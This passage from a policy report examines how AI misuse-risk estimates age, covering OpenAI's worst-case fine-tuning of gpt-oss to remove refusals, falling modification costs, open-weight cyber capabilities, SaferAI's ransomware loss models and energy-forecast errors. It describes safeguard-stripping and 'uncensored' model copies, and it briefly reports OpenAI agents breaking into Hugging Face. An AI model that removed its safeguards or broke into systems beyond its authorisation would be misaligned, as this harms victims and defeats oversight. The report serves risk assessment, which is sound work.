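The figure of 20 is the better basis for a capability threshold, because a threshold should indicate when the world has become more dangerous. The figure of 5 is relevant to whether a company should release a particular model, provided the rival's model will stay available and is just as easy to misuse. If a company publishes only the 5, readers cannot tell whether it is the first such increase or the fifth. Neither figure gives the absolute risk, which also depends on how many people try and how often somebody stops them.

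The two figures also go out of date at different speeds. The tools of 2021 won't change, so the figure of 20 needs revising only if people learn to get more out of the new model. The figure of 5 could be wrong within weeks if a rival releases something better, strengthens its filters or withdraws its model.

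## Open-weight models judged by the attacker's costs at release

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model when a risk estimate goes out of date. In a recent example from CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards.

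A developer that has published a model's weights (its trained parameters) can still reassess the model but can do very little about the result. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the release of a dangerous open-weight model as creating a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". An assumption about what attackers can afford therefore has to hold for as long as anyone finds the model useful, compared with about seven months for the assumptions in one of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

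### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, along with a study of how dangerous a determined attacker could make the larger one. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which is a poor guide to what a modified copy will do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore acted as the attacker. They trained a version that no longer refused, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

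OpenAI's imagined attacker understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for training models, can collect specialised data, and can spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The paper states all these assumptions but gives no date for the budget. It only implies that the attacker buys computing at 2025 prices and uses 2025 methods.

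| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed model o3 | One point better on one in-house test and worse on the rest; about equal on outside tests | No better on any test |
| Open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No measured comparison, but the model completed no simulated network attack without hints |

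OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both fields. It concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but didn't significantly advance them, which contributed to its decision to release the weights. OpenAI tested the rival open models without modifying them, which put them at a disadvantage, so gpt-oss probably adds less than the results suggest.

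The gap between the modified model and the High threshold may have been small, at least in biology. OpenAI released o3, which was below the threshold, in April 2025, and by July it was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. OpenAI had more staff and computing power than the imagined attacker, but an attacker with a copy of gpt-oss has years to work on it.

Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do so little after this one. Marginal risk is judged against rivals' models, and that comparison stays valid unusually long when those models are open, because nobody can withdraw their weights either. Comparisons with other rivals go out of date quickly. Wallace and colleagues also warned that developers should consider absolute risk, since a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release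 added much risk.

### What the same budget buys later

Suppose that modifying a model costs $1 million in computing on the day it is released, and that the cost of the same result then falls by a constant factor each year.

| Time after release | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| At release | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 year | $333,000 | $167,000 |
| 2 years | $111,000 | $28,000 |
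| 3 years | $37,000 | $4,600 |

These rates come from the debate over how quickly better algorithms cut the cost of training a model from scratch. They may not apply to modifying a finished model, since a method that makes training cheaper doesn't necessarily make modification cheaper. Nobody appears to have measured how fast the cost of modification falls.

The table also covers only computing. If the attacker needs another $500,000 for staff and data, and that cost stays the same, the total falls from $1.5 million to $611,000 after two years at the slower rate, a factor of about 2.5 instead of nine. The cost of expertise could fall too, as newer AI models take over more of the work. Wallace and colleagues noted that assembling some of their training data probably took more skill than a novice would have. The assumption that novices lack the necessary skill may become outdated sooner than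 the one about computing.

Falling prices alone don't overturn the study's conclusion, but they reduce the number of attackers it covers. If $1 million of computing in 2025 couldn't make gpt-oss seriously dangerous, an attacker who gets the same result for $111,000 in 2027 hasn't gained a dangerous model either. At release, the test covered anyone who could spend up to $1 million. Two years later, at the slower rate, it covers only those who spend less than $111,000. An attacker with $1 million can then do what would have cost $9 million at release, or $36 million at the faster rate. The $9 million figure is near the top of the seven-figure range that OpenAI assumed, and $36 million is far above it.

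The price of modifying a model doesn't matter to users who can get a copy that someone else has already paid to modify. A modified model can be copied for free, as easily as the original, and Wallace and colleagues mention that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

### Improvements that reach an old model

A larger budget would make gpt-oss more dangerous only if the model had more ability to bring out, and in the 2025 study it seemed to have little. Having several copies of the model vote on biology questions didn't improve its answers. In hacking, none of the additional techniques OpenAI tried raised scores by more than four percentage points. The model mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up too early, and specialised training didn't fix these.

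Repeated attempts worked better, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles with 367 attempts at each. They thought a well-funded attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but that the number would deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. If running costs fall threefold a year, 367 attempts will cost as much after two years as 41 did at release, but the lower cost won't make them harder to detect.

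Older evidence suggests that people can improve a finished model a good deal. Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques for doing this in 2023 and found gains equivalent to large increases in training computation. They sorted the techniques into five kinds: tools such as web browsers, better prompts, software that organises the model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and better training data. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training, so a wide range of people could make such improvements. This was one reason they expected the improvements to be hard to govern. However, the models they surveyed were much weaker than gpt-oss, and OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive training of this sort before releasing it.

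UK AISI's newer *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models on a software engineering test. In late 2024, the best available surrounding software raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a basic set-up. Historically, the newest model with a basic set-up did no better than the previous generation's best combination of model and software. An assessor who tested an open model with simple tools could therefore have missed more than a generation of progress. The difference has since shrunk, but the institute can't tell whether the software now matters less or the test has become too easy. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools and listed this among the reasons they might have underestimated gpt-oss.

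The most worrying recent case is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and attributed all the gains to additional training. Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks. According to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, GLM-5.2 was probably already the most capable open model for hacking when it came out. If Z.ai's account is right, an assessment of GLM-5.2 in June would not have shown how much more training could improve the same base model by August.

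This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's failure to make gpt-oss much better at hacking. Perhaps the base model behind GLM-5.2 had more unused potential. Or perhaps training methods improved in the intervening year, in which case OpenAI's result is out of date for gpt-oss too. Somebody could find out by repeating the 2025 study on the same weights with current methods. That would be an inexpensive way to learn how quickly such assessments go out of date, and it would carry little extra risk if the testers kept the modified model to themselves.

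An attacker can also use an old model alongside newer ones, giving each the part of the job it does best, and tests of gpt-oss alone in 2025 could not have measured the risk from this.

### Whether stronger models make an old release irrelevant

A defender of the 2025 decision could argue that attackers will have switched to better models long before modification becomes cheap. The lag between open and closed models suggests how quickly they would switch.

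| Estimate | Models or period | How far open models trail closed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, hacking | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

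The first and last rows come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the institute's findings. The estimates don't show a clear trend, because the two organisations use different tests and each result depends on one or two leading models. But in every estimate, open models reach a given level of ability within a year of the best closed ones.

For gpt-oss the reply is fairly strong. On Epoch AI's general index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released 11 days earlier, scores 145.8. In January 2026 Moonshot released the open model Kimi K2.5, which scores 148.2, slightly above the 147.3 of o3. Within six months of the gpt-oss release, then, anyone could download an unmodified model about as capable as the closed one that OpenAI had used as its yardstick. (The margins of error are several points wide, so these rankings are rough.)

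General ability is an imperfect guide to danger, though. On one OpenAI test of practical problems in laboratory work, gpt-oss clearly beat the rival open models, including some that Epoch's index ranks higher. An old model can stay useful for one dangerous task after newer models have overtaken it at most other tasks.

The larger problem is that the newer models can't be recalled either. They reduce how much gpt-oss adds to the danger, but they don't reduce the total danger. The developer of the strongest open model also can't use this reply, because attackers are moving to that model.

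Newer open models also make attacks cheaper even when attackers don't modify them. UK AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference. The gap between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 was only about 2.5-fold. These are advertised prices, which may not reflect the provider's computing costs, but the gaps differ so much that a single assumed rate of cost decline is unreliable.

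### Whether defences improve fast enough

Cheaper tools may be of little use to attackers if their targets have become harder to attack. Under the square-root rule in the earlier toy model, a threefold yearly fall in the cost of an attack raises the hazard by a factor of 1.73 a year. To keep the risk constant, defenders would have to cut attackers' success by 42% a year, or by 59% if the cost fell sixfold. Both figures are below the toy model's 68%, but defenders would have to repeat the cut every year for as long as people use the open-weight model.

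This is at least possible in computer security, because neither old nor new models can exploit a flaw once it is repaired. Defenders with access to the best closed models can also look for weaknesses for several months before open models catch up.

Open models also help defenders directly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, safety filters on closed Claude models blocked part of the company's investigation, so it used open models instead. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter that month that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a dispute over how much open models help defenders. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions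 more. Henry Papadatos, director of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

Epoch AI's research on the Firefox browser supports Papadatos on this point. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes before users receive the corrected browser. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers could locate a flaw from its fix, so the fixes helped defenders only if users received the update quickly.

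Biology has no equivalent of a software update. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach OpenAI's High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. They wrote that safe releases would then probably need new safeguards and more investment in society's resilience to biological and other threats. Without that investment, the assumption that defences will keep up is much weaker for biological weapons than for hacking.

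### How long a generous budget lasts

OpenAI assumed an attacker with more money and skill than most real criminals have, so the study already contained a safety margin, though OpenAI didn't describe it as one. If the attackers who matter can spend $100,000, a test that assumes $1 million has a tenfold margin. By the formula for safety margins, that margin lasts 25 months if costs fall threefold a year and 15 months if they fall sixfold.

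That would be ample for a hosted model, since a new assessment is due within months, but it probably isn't enough for published weights. Covering five years would take a 243-fold margin at the slower rate and almost a 7,800-fold margin at the faster one. Nobody is going to spend the $24 million needed for the smaller margin, let alone $780 million for the larger, on testing whether a criminal could misuse a free model.

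A better approach is to show how the danger changes as the attacker's budget grows. If a model's scores stop rising well before the testers run out of money, cheaper computing matters much less. Wallace and colleagues did some of this when they tested voting and repeated attempts. This approach wouldn't account for new methods, but it would separate the part of the estimate that depends on price from the part that depends on technique.

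### Open releases in 2026

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the newest leading models at hacking. The Decoder reported that it still outperformed GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. The main finding compares Kimi K3 with closed models at the time of release, so it can't establish what people will be able to do with the weights later.

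Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3 in August. It gave selected security partners access first while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for hacking. Two weeks of early access is enough to repair some flaws that the partners find, but it is much shorter than the four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones.

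Meta released a smaller open model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg used the release to call for fewer hurdles for American open models. The model's documentation, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It rates the chemical and biological risk as no higher than moderate.

None of these developers appears to have published an estimate of what misuse would cost a year or more after release, and neither did OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI came closest, because it asked how easily others could apply stronger methods once they had the weights. It also stated the budget it assumed for an attacker, so anyone who disagrees about how fast costs fall can redo the calculation. A rating such as "moderate", given without its assumptions, doesn't allow that. Governments might not require more disclosure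 soon. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed models but reportedly not open ones.

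## Quantitative models of AI-assisted cybercrime

For cybercrime, the non-profit SaferAI has tried to produce risk estimates that readers can recalculate when an assumption goes out of date. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models that each produce an expected loss in dollars per year:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

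### Building the ransomware model

Each risk model specifies an attacker, a target and a method. The attackers range from a hobbyist with up to $1,000 to the top cyber unit of a leading state, and the attacks include invoice fraud, sabotage of power utilities and theft of weapons designs. Murray and colleagues left out attacks where they expected AI to make little difference, so the nine results aren't a fair sample of cybercrime.

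The most fully developed scenario concerns ransomware gangs of about ten people with around $1 million in resources. A gang breaks into a firm of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public-facing web application, copies its data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom.

Murray and colleagues next estimated the losses without AI. They counted the gangs by starting with about 700 "affiliates", the people and groups who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by someone else. They assumed that 200 of these are ten-person gangs, that 40% of those gangs target firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten gangs. Each makes about 200 attempts a year, and 6.4% of attempts succeed. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly in recovery costs. Multiplying these figures gives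 losses of $102 million a year.

To see where AI might help, the researchers split the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what hackers do. The steps include getting in, gaining more control over a machine and moving to other machines on the network. The gang has to complete all of them, so its overall chance of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the chance of completing a step after completing the one before. Small improvements compound. If AI raises the chance of success at three steps from 50% to 60%, the overall chance rises by a factor of 1.73. The formula doesn't allow for partial success, such as stealing only some of the data.

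Experts then estimated how AI changes each input. The researchers measured AI's ability with the benchmarks Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. They asked the experts, for example, how likely the gang would be to complete a step with an AI that can solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. Experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them.

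Finally, a computer simulation combines the answers. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each input from that expert's range and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible yearly losses.

The nine experts covered only the scenario about ransomware against smaller firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

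### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. Phishing by amateurs had the largest relative increase, since AI can already research victims and write personalised emails. No single input explained the increases across all scenarios.

The expected loss fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Claude's imaginary experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall occurred because Claude often gave a narrower range than the original estimate, which removed the high values that pull up an average.

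The researchers also had Claude estimate the scenario the human experts had covered. Its probability estimates were close to theirs, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be much too low. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions and consider the models more useful for comparing risks.

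### Which inputs change with a new AI model

When AI improves, attacks become more likely to succeed, and easier attacks also attract more attackers. An assessor might easily overlook the second effect. SaferAI's models include both but hold several other factors fixed.

| Input | What happens when a better AI model appears |
|---|---|
| Success at the harder steps | Changes with the AI's benchmark score |
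| Number of attackers and attempts by each | Changes with the benchmark score |
| Ransom and recovery costs | Change with the benchmark score |
| Success at steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time | Stays the same |
| Defenders' behaviour | Stays the same |
| Attackers' use of AI | All of them use it fully, and no safeguards stop them |
| Crime statistics behind the original estimate | Stay the same until somebody replaces them |
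| Experts' views of what each score means | Stay as they were in 2025 |

SaferAI doesn't have to consult the experts again for each new AI model, because they have already given answers for benchmark scores higher than any AI had achieved. But once an AI can solve the hardest task on both benchmarks, the estimated loss cannot rise any further. The price of AI isn't an input, so if an AI with the same score becomes ten times cheaper to run, the estimated loss stays the same, even though gangs could afford to use it far more.

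A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how much the choice of fixed inputs can matter. Each successful attack causes $500,000 of damage.

| What the assessor updates | Groups | Attempts per group | Success rate | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 10 | 2% | $10 million |
| Success rate with AI | 100 | 10 | 3% | $15 million |
| Also groups and attempts | 200 | 15 | 3% | $45 million |
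| Also better defences | 200 | 15 | 1.5% | $22.5 million |

An assessor who updates only the success rate estimates a loss of $15 million, which is a third of the loss if defences stay the same and two-thirds of the loss if defenders halve the success rate. SaferAI's method corresponds to the third row, so in this example its estimate would be twice the true loss if defenders halved the success rate. To bring the loss back to $10 million, defenders would have to cut the success rate by 78%, from 3% to about 0.67%.

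The changes in SaferAI's ransomware model are smaller, by Claude's estimates. The most likely number of gangs rises from 10 without AI to about 12 with the AI of late 2025, and to 18 with an AI that solves every benchmark task. Attempts per gang rise from 200 to about 215 and 250 in the same two cases. Holding both inputs at their values without AI would understate the total number of attempts by a factor of roughly 1.3 in the first case and 2.2 in the second.

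Murray and colleagues left out changes in defence because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. That is plausible for small firms in the short term, but it is a weaker reason to assume that defences won't improve over several years, particularly if losses rise enough to worry insurers and governments.

### Visible assumptions as a defence

The best argument for these models is that readers can change any assumption they disagree with. For example, Murray and colleagues were unsure what share of gangs both steal and encrypt data. Some of their sources reported data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, while another reported a second form of extortion in about 41% of attacks. They chose 40% because that source was the easiest to apply. A reader who prefers 80% gets about 19 gangs instead of 10, and a yearly loss of about $190 million instead of $102 million.

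This is an advantage over a rating in words, but somebody still has to make the correction. When the researchers set the level for the best current AI on BountyBench, the public results didn't yet include newer models, so they used OpenAI's o3, which was already out of date when they published. They wrote that this probably understated how much current AI helps attackers.

The results for "current AI" also depend on how Murray and colleagues converted o3's results into a level. They ranked 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, and o3 had solved numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. They then counted up from the easiest task for as long as the sum of the ranks stayed within 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, and the 15th would take the total past 113. The risk model therefore treats o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved three much harder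 ones. Murray and colleagues explain the procedure in an appendix and call it imperfect, but a reader who looked only at the main results would probably not guess that "current AI" meant this.

Some corrections also require more than changing one number, because the risk models treat their inputs as independent of one another. If a reader expects defenders to halve attackers' success rate, halving the final loss accounts for that change alone. Gangs that fail more often might also make more attempts or switch to other victims.

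### Asking experts for the total instead

In an online discussion of the risk models, a critic suggested showing experts a new AI model and asking them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. Experts could then allow for effects that SaferAI's multiplication leaves out, such as attackers rushing into a profitable kind of crime or victims spending more on defence.

Jakub Krys, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that experts find narrow questions easier to think about and agree on. He cited a textbook that draws on studies from 1988 to 1996 in favour of breaking questions down, but noted that the studies are old and might not apply here. He was also unsure whether the benefit remains after the answers are multiplied together.

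The critic was unimpressed that experts agree more easily about individual steps, arguing that if they agree about each step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and SaferAI has already decided that for them. Krys answered that people who give different totals may be imagining different attacks. Narrow questions make it easier to tell a misunderstanding from a real disagreement.

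Direct estimates might well be more accurate on the day experts make them, because experts can take defenders into account without modelling them. But direct estimates are harder to update. If an expert predicts $200 million a year and defences then improve, nobody can tell whether the expert had already allowed for that improvement. Readers of SaferAI's models know that the models had not. That is a good reason to keep the separate inputs in an estimate that people will still use a year later, even if the total is somewhat less accurate. Krys would like to use both methods and check one against the other, but SaferAI has so far lacked the time and money.

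He conceded that the models' biggest drawback for now was probably that they are static, and agreed that the number of attacks could jump once criminals saw that a method paid. Statistical techniques could link the inputs, but experts would have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might make the result worse.

The critic also doubted that one can learn much from benchmark scores about the likely impact of an AI model such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Krys agreed that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of the current approach. Some experts had told SaferAI that a benchmark task had little to do with the step they were supposed to estimate. For example, the researchers linked the size of the ransom to Cybench because that benchmark includes cryptography puzzles, but they admitted that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark.

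SaferAI is working on adding other evidence, including tests on simulated networks and records of real incidents. This would help, but it could make the experts' task much longer. For each input, an expert now considers five levels of one benchmark. If the input depended on two five-level benchmarks, the expert would have to consider 25 combinations.

### How quickly estimates of progress go out of date

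SaferAI's models estimate the loss at a given level of AI ability but don't predict when AI will reach that level. An estimate for a particular year also requires a rate of progress, and published rates can go out of date within months.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, UK AISI measured cyber tasks by how long they would take a human expert. The length of task that AI could complete half the time without help rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. It described this figure as an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter, and it warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

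In May 2026, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's related measure, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Because the measures differ, this isn't a direct revision of the earlier eight-month figure, but anyone using that figure as a general guide to progress had reason to reconsider. The table shows how far the two rates diverge for an AI that starts with one-hour tasks.

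| Time from the start | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.8 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 2 years | 8 hours | 52 hours |

In Claude's estimates for the ransomware scenario, the most likely yearly loss only about doubles, from $103 million with the AI of late 2025 to $196 million with one that solves every benchmark task, so a sixfold difference in task length doesn't mean a sixfold difference in losses. The human experts expected a much steeper rise. The faster rate mainly means that any increase in losses would come sooner.

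It also means the experts' own answers need updating sooner. SaferAI says a full expert study of one scenario takes eight weeks and costs about $10,000, so nine would cost about $90,000, which is not much for a government or a large AI developer. Finding the experts is probably harder, since most of those SaferAI approached for the first study didn't take part.

### Checking the models against real losses

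SaferAI has not yet tested its models against records of real incidents, though it plans to. Murray and colleagues did roughly check their estimate of ransomware income without AI. In that estimate, their ten gangs would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If everyone in the ransomware business earned about the same, the worldwide total would be about $600 million. The research firm Chainalysis put ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million.

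That is reassuringly close, but the check covers only ransoms, not recovery costs, which make up about 80% of the damage in this scenario. It also tests only the baseline without AI, not the increase that AI causes.

Unusually detailed loss figures for 2025 and 2026 could in principle test that increase. National or worldwide totals combine many kinds of crime, while the ransomware model covers one kind of gang attacking one size of firm in one way. Totals also reflect better defences and police action, which the models leave out. According to surveys by the security company Sophos, which Murray and colleagues used, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025, and recovery costs fell by nearly half. AI was improving over that period, but the fall doesn't show that it failed to help attackers, because losses might have fallen further without it.

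Ordinary changes in crime can also be larger than the effects the models predict. Claude's estimates imply about 20% more gangs with the AI of late 2025 than with no AI, while one of the paper's sources reported a 40% rise in active ransomware groups between 2023 and 2024. Sources also differ on the same quantity. CrowdStrike reported an average ransom payment of $2.73 million for 2024, while Coveware reported about $550,000 for early 2025. A researcher who switched from one source to the other could mistake this difference for a fivefold fall in payments.

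The models' estimates are so uncertain that they are difficult to prove wrong. With the AI of late 2025, Claude's estimates of the yearly loss in the ransomware scenario range from $8.8 million at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th. The top is about 200 times the bottom, so almost any plausible loss would fall within the range.

A very large predicted increase would be easier to test. If the human experts' answers implied a tenfold rise and losses in that scenario stayed flat for two years, something in the model would probably be wrong. The error might still be in the assumption that every gang uses AI fully. To check that, researchers would need to know how many gangs do, which is hard to find out because criminals have little reason to disclose it.

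Estimating what losses would be without AI will also become harder. Murray and colleagues included some statistics from 2025, but argued that AI had been too weak to help attackers much in the period their data mostly covered. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench tasks. That argument won't work for crime statistics from 2026. If SaferAI keeps the old figures, it will miss changes in ransoms and recovery costs that have nothing to do with AI. If it uses new ones, its estimate of losses without AI will include some of AI's effect. This could understate AI's added effect, much as an updated baseline can in a developer's safety policy.

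More of a cybercrime model can be checked if its inputs are examined one at a time. Investigators can often establish how a gang got in, how long it stayed in the network and whether its victim had working backups. If AI is making break-ins easier, a larger share of attempts should succeed, even if better backups keep total losses down. Calculating that share requires counting failed attempts as well as successful ones. Failed attempts are the main gap in the evidence because neither attackers nor victims usually report them.

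Loss records are least useful for rare disasters. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), presents a separate risk model for self-spreading programs similar to WannaCry and NotPetya, which SaferAI's nine scenarios don't cover. A July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, listed in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, considers a US power grid blackout affecting around 100 million people for about a week, which would be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A year or two of ordinary losses would reveal almost nothing about the chance of such an attack.

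## Energy, budget and oil-reserve projections with a track record

Few AI risk assessments have been compared with outcomes, because the assessments are too recent and the worst harms they consider are too rare. Energy agencies, budget offices and oil companies have been making projections with fixed inputs for decades, and anyone can check their old figures against what happened. None of them was estimating the chance of a catastrophe, so their record is mainly useful for learning whether fixed inputs tend to make projections too high or too low, and how people misread the results.

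### The return of the current-policies scenario

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes a World Energy Outlook every year with several scenarios for the coming decades. Its Current Policies Scenario includes only laws and measures already in place. Its Stated Policies Scenario also includes plans that governments have put forward but not yet adopted, to the extent that the IEA finds them feasible. *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) gives the example of Japan, where new cars should use about 4 litres of fuel per 100 km by 2030. The IEA assumes that this figure stays at about 4 litres after 2030 under current policies but falls to about 3 litres by 2050 under stated policies.

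Such differences become large globally. In the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, oil demand levels off at 102 million barrels a day around 2030 under stated policies, but grows to 113 million by 2050 under current policies.

In this scenario, the IEA holds the law fixed and also takes a cautious view of how fast new technology spreads. The world adds about 540 gigawatts of solar power a year until 2035, the same as today, after many years of rapid growth. Bousso (2025), in *IEA’s bullish oil outlook is a nod to Trump*, objects most to the assumption that electric cars stay at about 15% of sales in countries such as the United States and India, even though they are getting cheaper. The IEA itself warns against calling the scenario "business as usual", because rapid change is now usual in many places. A reader who corrects the scenario for new laws therefore still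 has to correct it for how fast technology spreads.

The IEA dropped the scenario in 2020 and brought it back in November 2025. It says it did so because the pandemic had thrown energy markets and policy into turmoil, which has since passed. The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years* (2025) reports that the IEA dropped the scenario after campaigners said it understated the growth of renewables. In the months before the scenario returned, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the agency's projections of peak fossil-fuel demand "total nonsense" and said the US, which pays 14% of the IEA's budget, would reform the agency or withdraw its support. The IEA denies responding to this pressure and says its member governments were interested in multiple scenarios.

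Evans and Nam (2025), in *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*, recall that the IEA also dropped the scenario because, in 2020, it found it "difficult to imagine" such a path prevailing. If the scenario is meant only to show where present laws lead, and not to be read as a forecast, it doesn't matter whether governments will really stop passing new ones. By dropping it partly because it was implausible, the IEA treated it as something closer to a forecast.

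A decent argument for the current-policies scenario is that plans can fail. In 2025 the IEA cut its stated-policies figure for US renewable capacity in 2035 by 30% compared with the previous year's outlook, because American policy had changed. But much of the support that Congress withdrew that year was already law, so a current-policies scenario published in 2024 would have been too optimistic as well. Assuming that current law will stay the same keeps unfulfilled promises out of a projection, but the projection can still be wrong if a government repeals the law.

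The IEA kept the current-policies scenario in its 2026 outlook, based on policies in place by August of that year. Over a short period, some of its results differ little from those of the stated-policies scenario. According to Down To Earth's *COP31*, electricity supplies 28% of the energy people use in 2035 under current policies and 29% under stated policies. By 2100, the two scenarios differ by about 0.4°C of warming.

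### How past projections did on solar costs

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams that build integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and climate and inform the UN's climate panel. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, while the actual fall was 15% a year.

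Compounding these rates over ten years shows how large the error became.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020, if 2010 is 100 | Compared with the actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (cost held fixed) | 100 | 5.1 times |
| 2.6% (average projection) | 77 | 3.9 times |
| 6% (higher than any projection) | 54 | 2.7 times |
| 15% (actual) | 20 | – |

The average projection was only a little more accurate than assuming no progress at all. The modellers had allowed for a trend, but it was so weak that most of the error remained.

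Laws that changed after 2010 can't explain all of this, because even the most favourable projections Way and colleagues could find, from scenarios with aggressive climate policy and fast innovation, were consistently much higher than real costs. The projections were too high partly because modellers assumed that the cost of solar power would never fall below a set floor. They added floors because many of these models calculate investment with future prices already known, and without limits the models may install solar panels faster than anybody could build them. But real costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence that such floors exist.

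Policy and technical progress are still hard to separate, because panels get cheaper partly through making more of them. Way and colleagues use Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Suppose this percentage is 20% and production doubles three times, so the cost falls to 51% of its starting value. A modeller who knows the 20% but expects subsidies to end and production to double only once projects a cost of 80%. This is 56% too high, entirely because of the policy assumption. Another modeller who foresees all three doublings but assumes a fall of only 10% each time projects 73%, which is 42% too high, entirely because of the technology assumption. Rerunning the old model with the production that actually occurred shows which mistake its modeller made.

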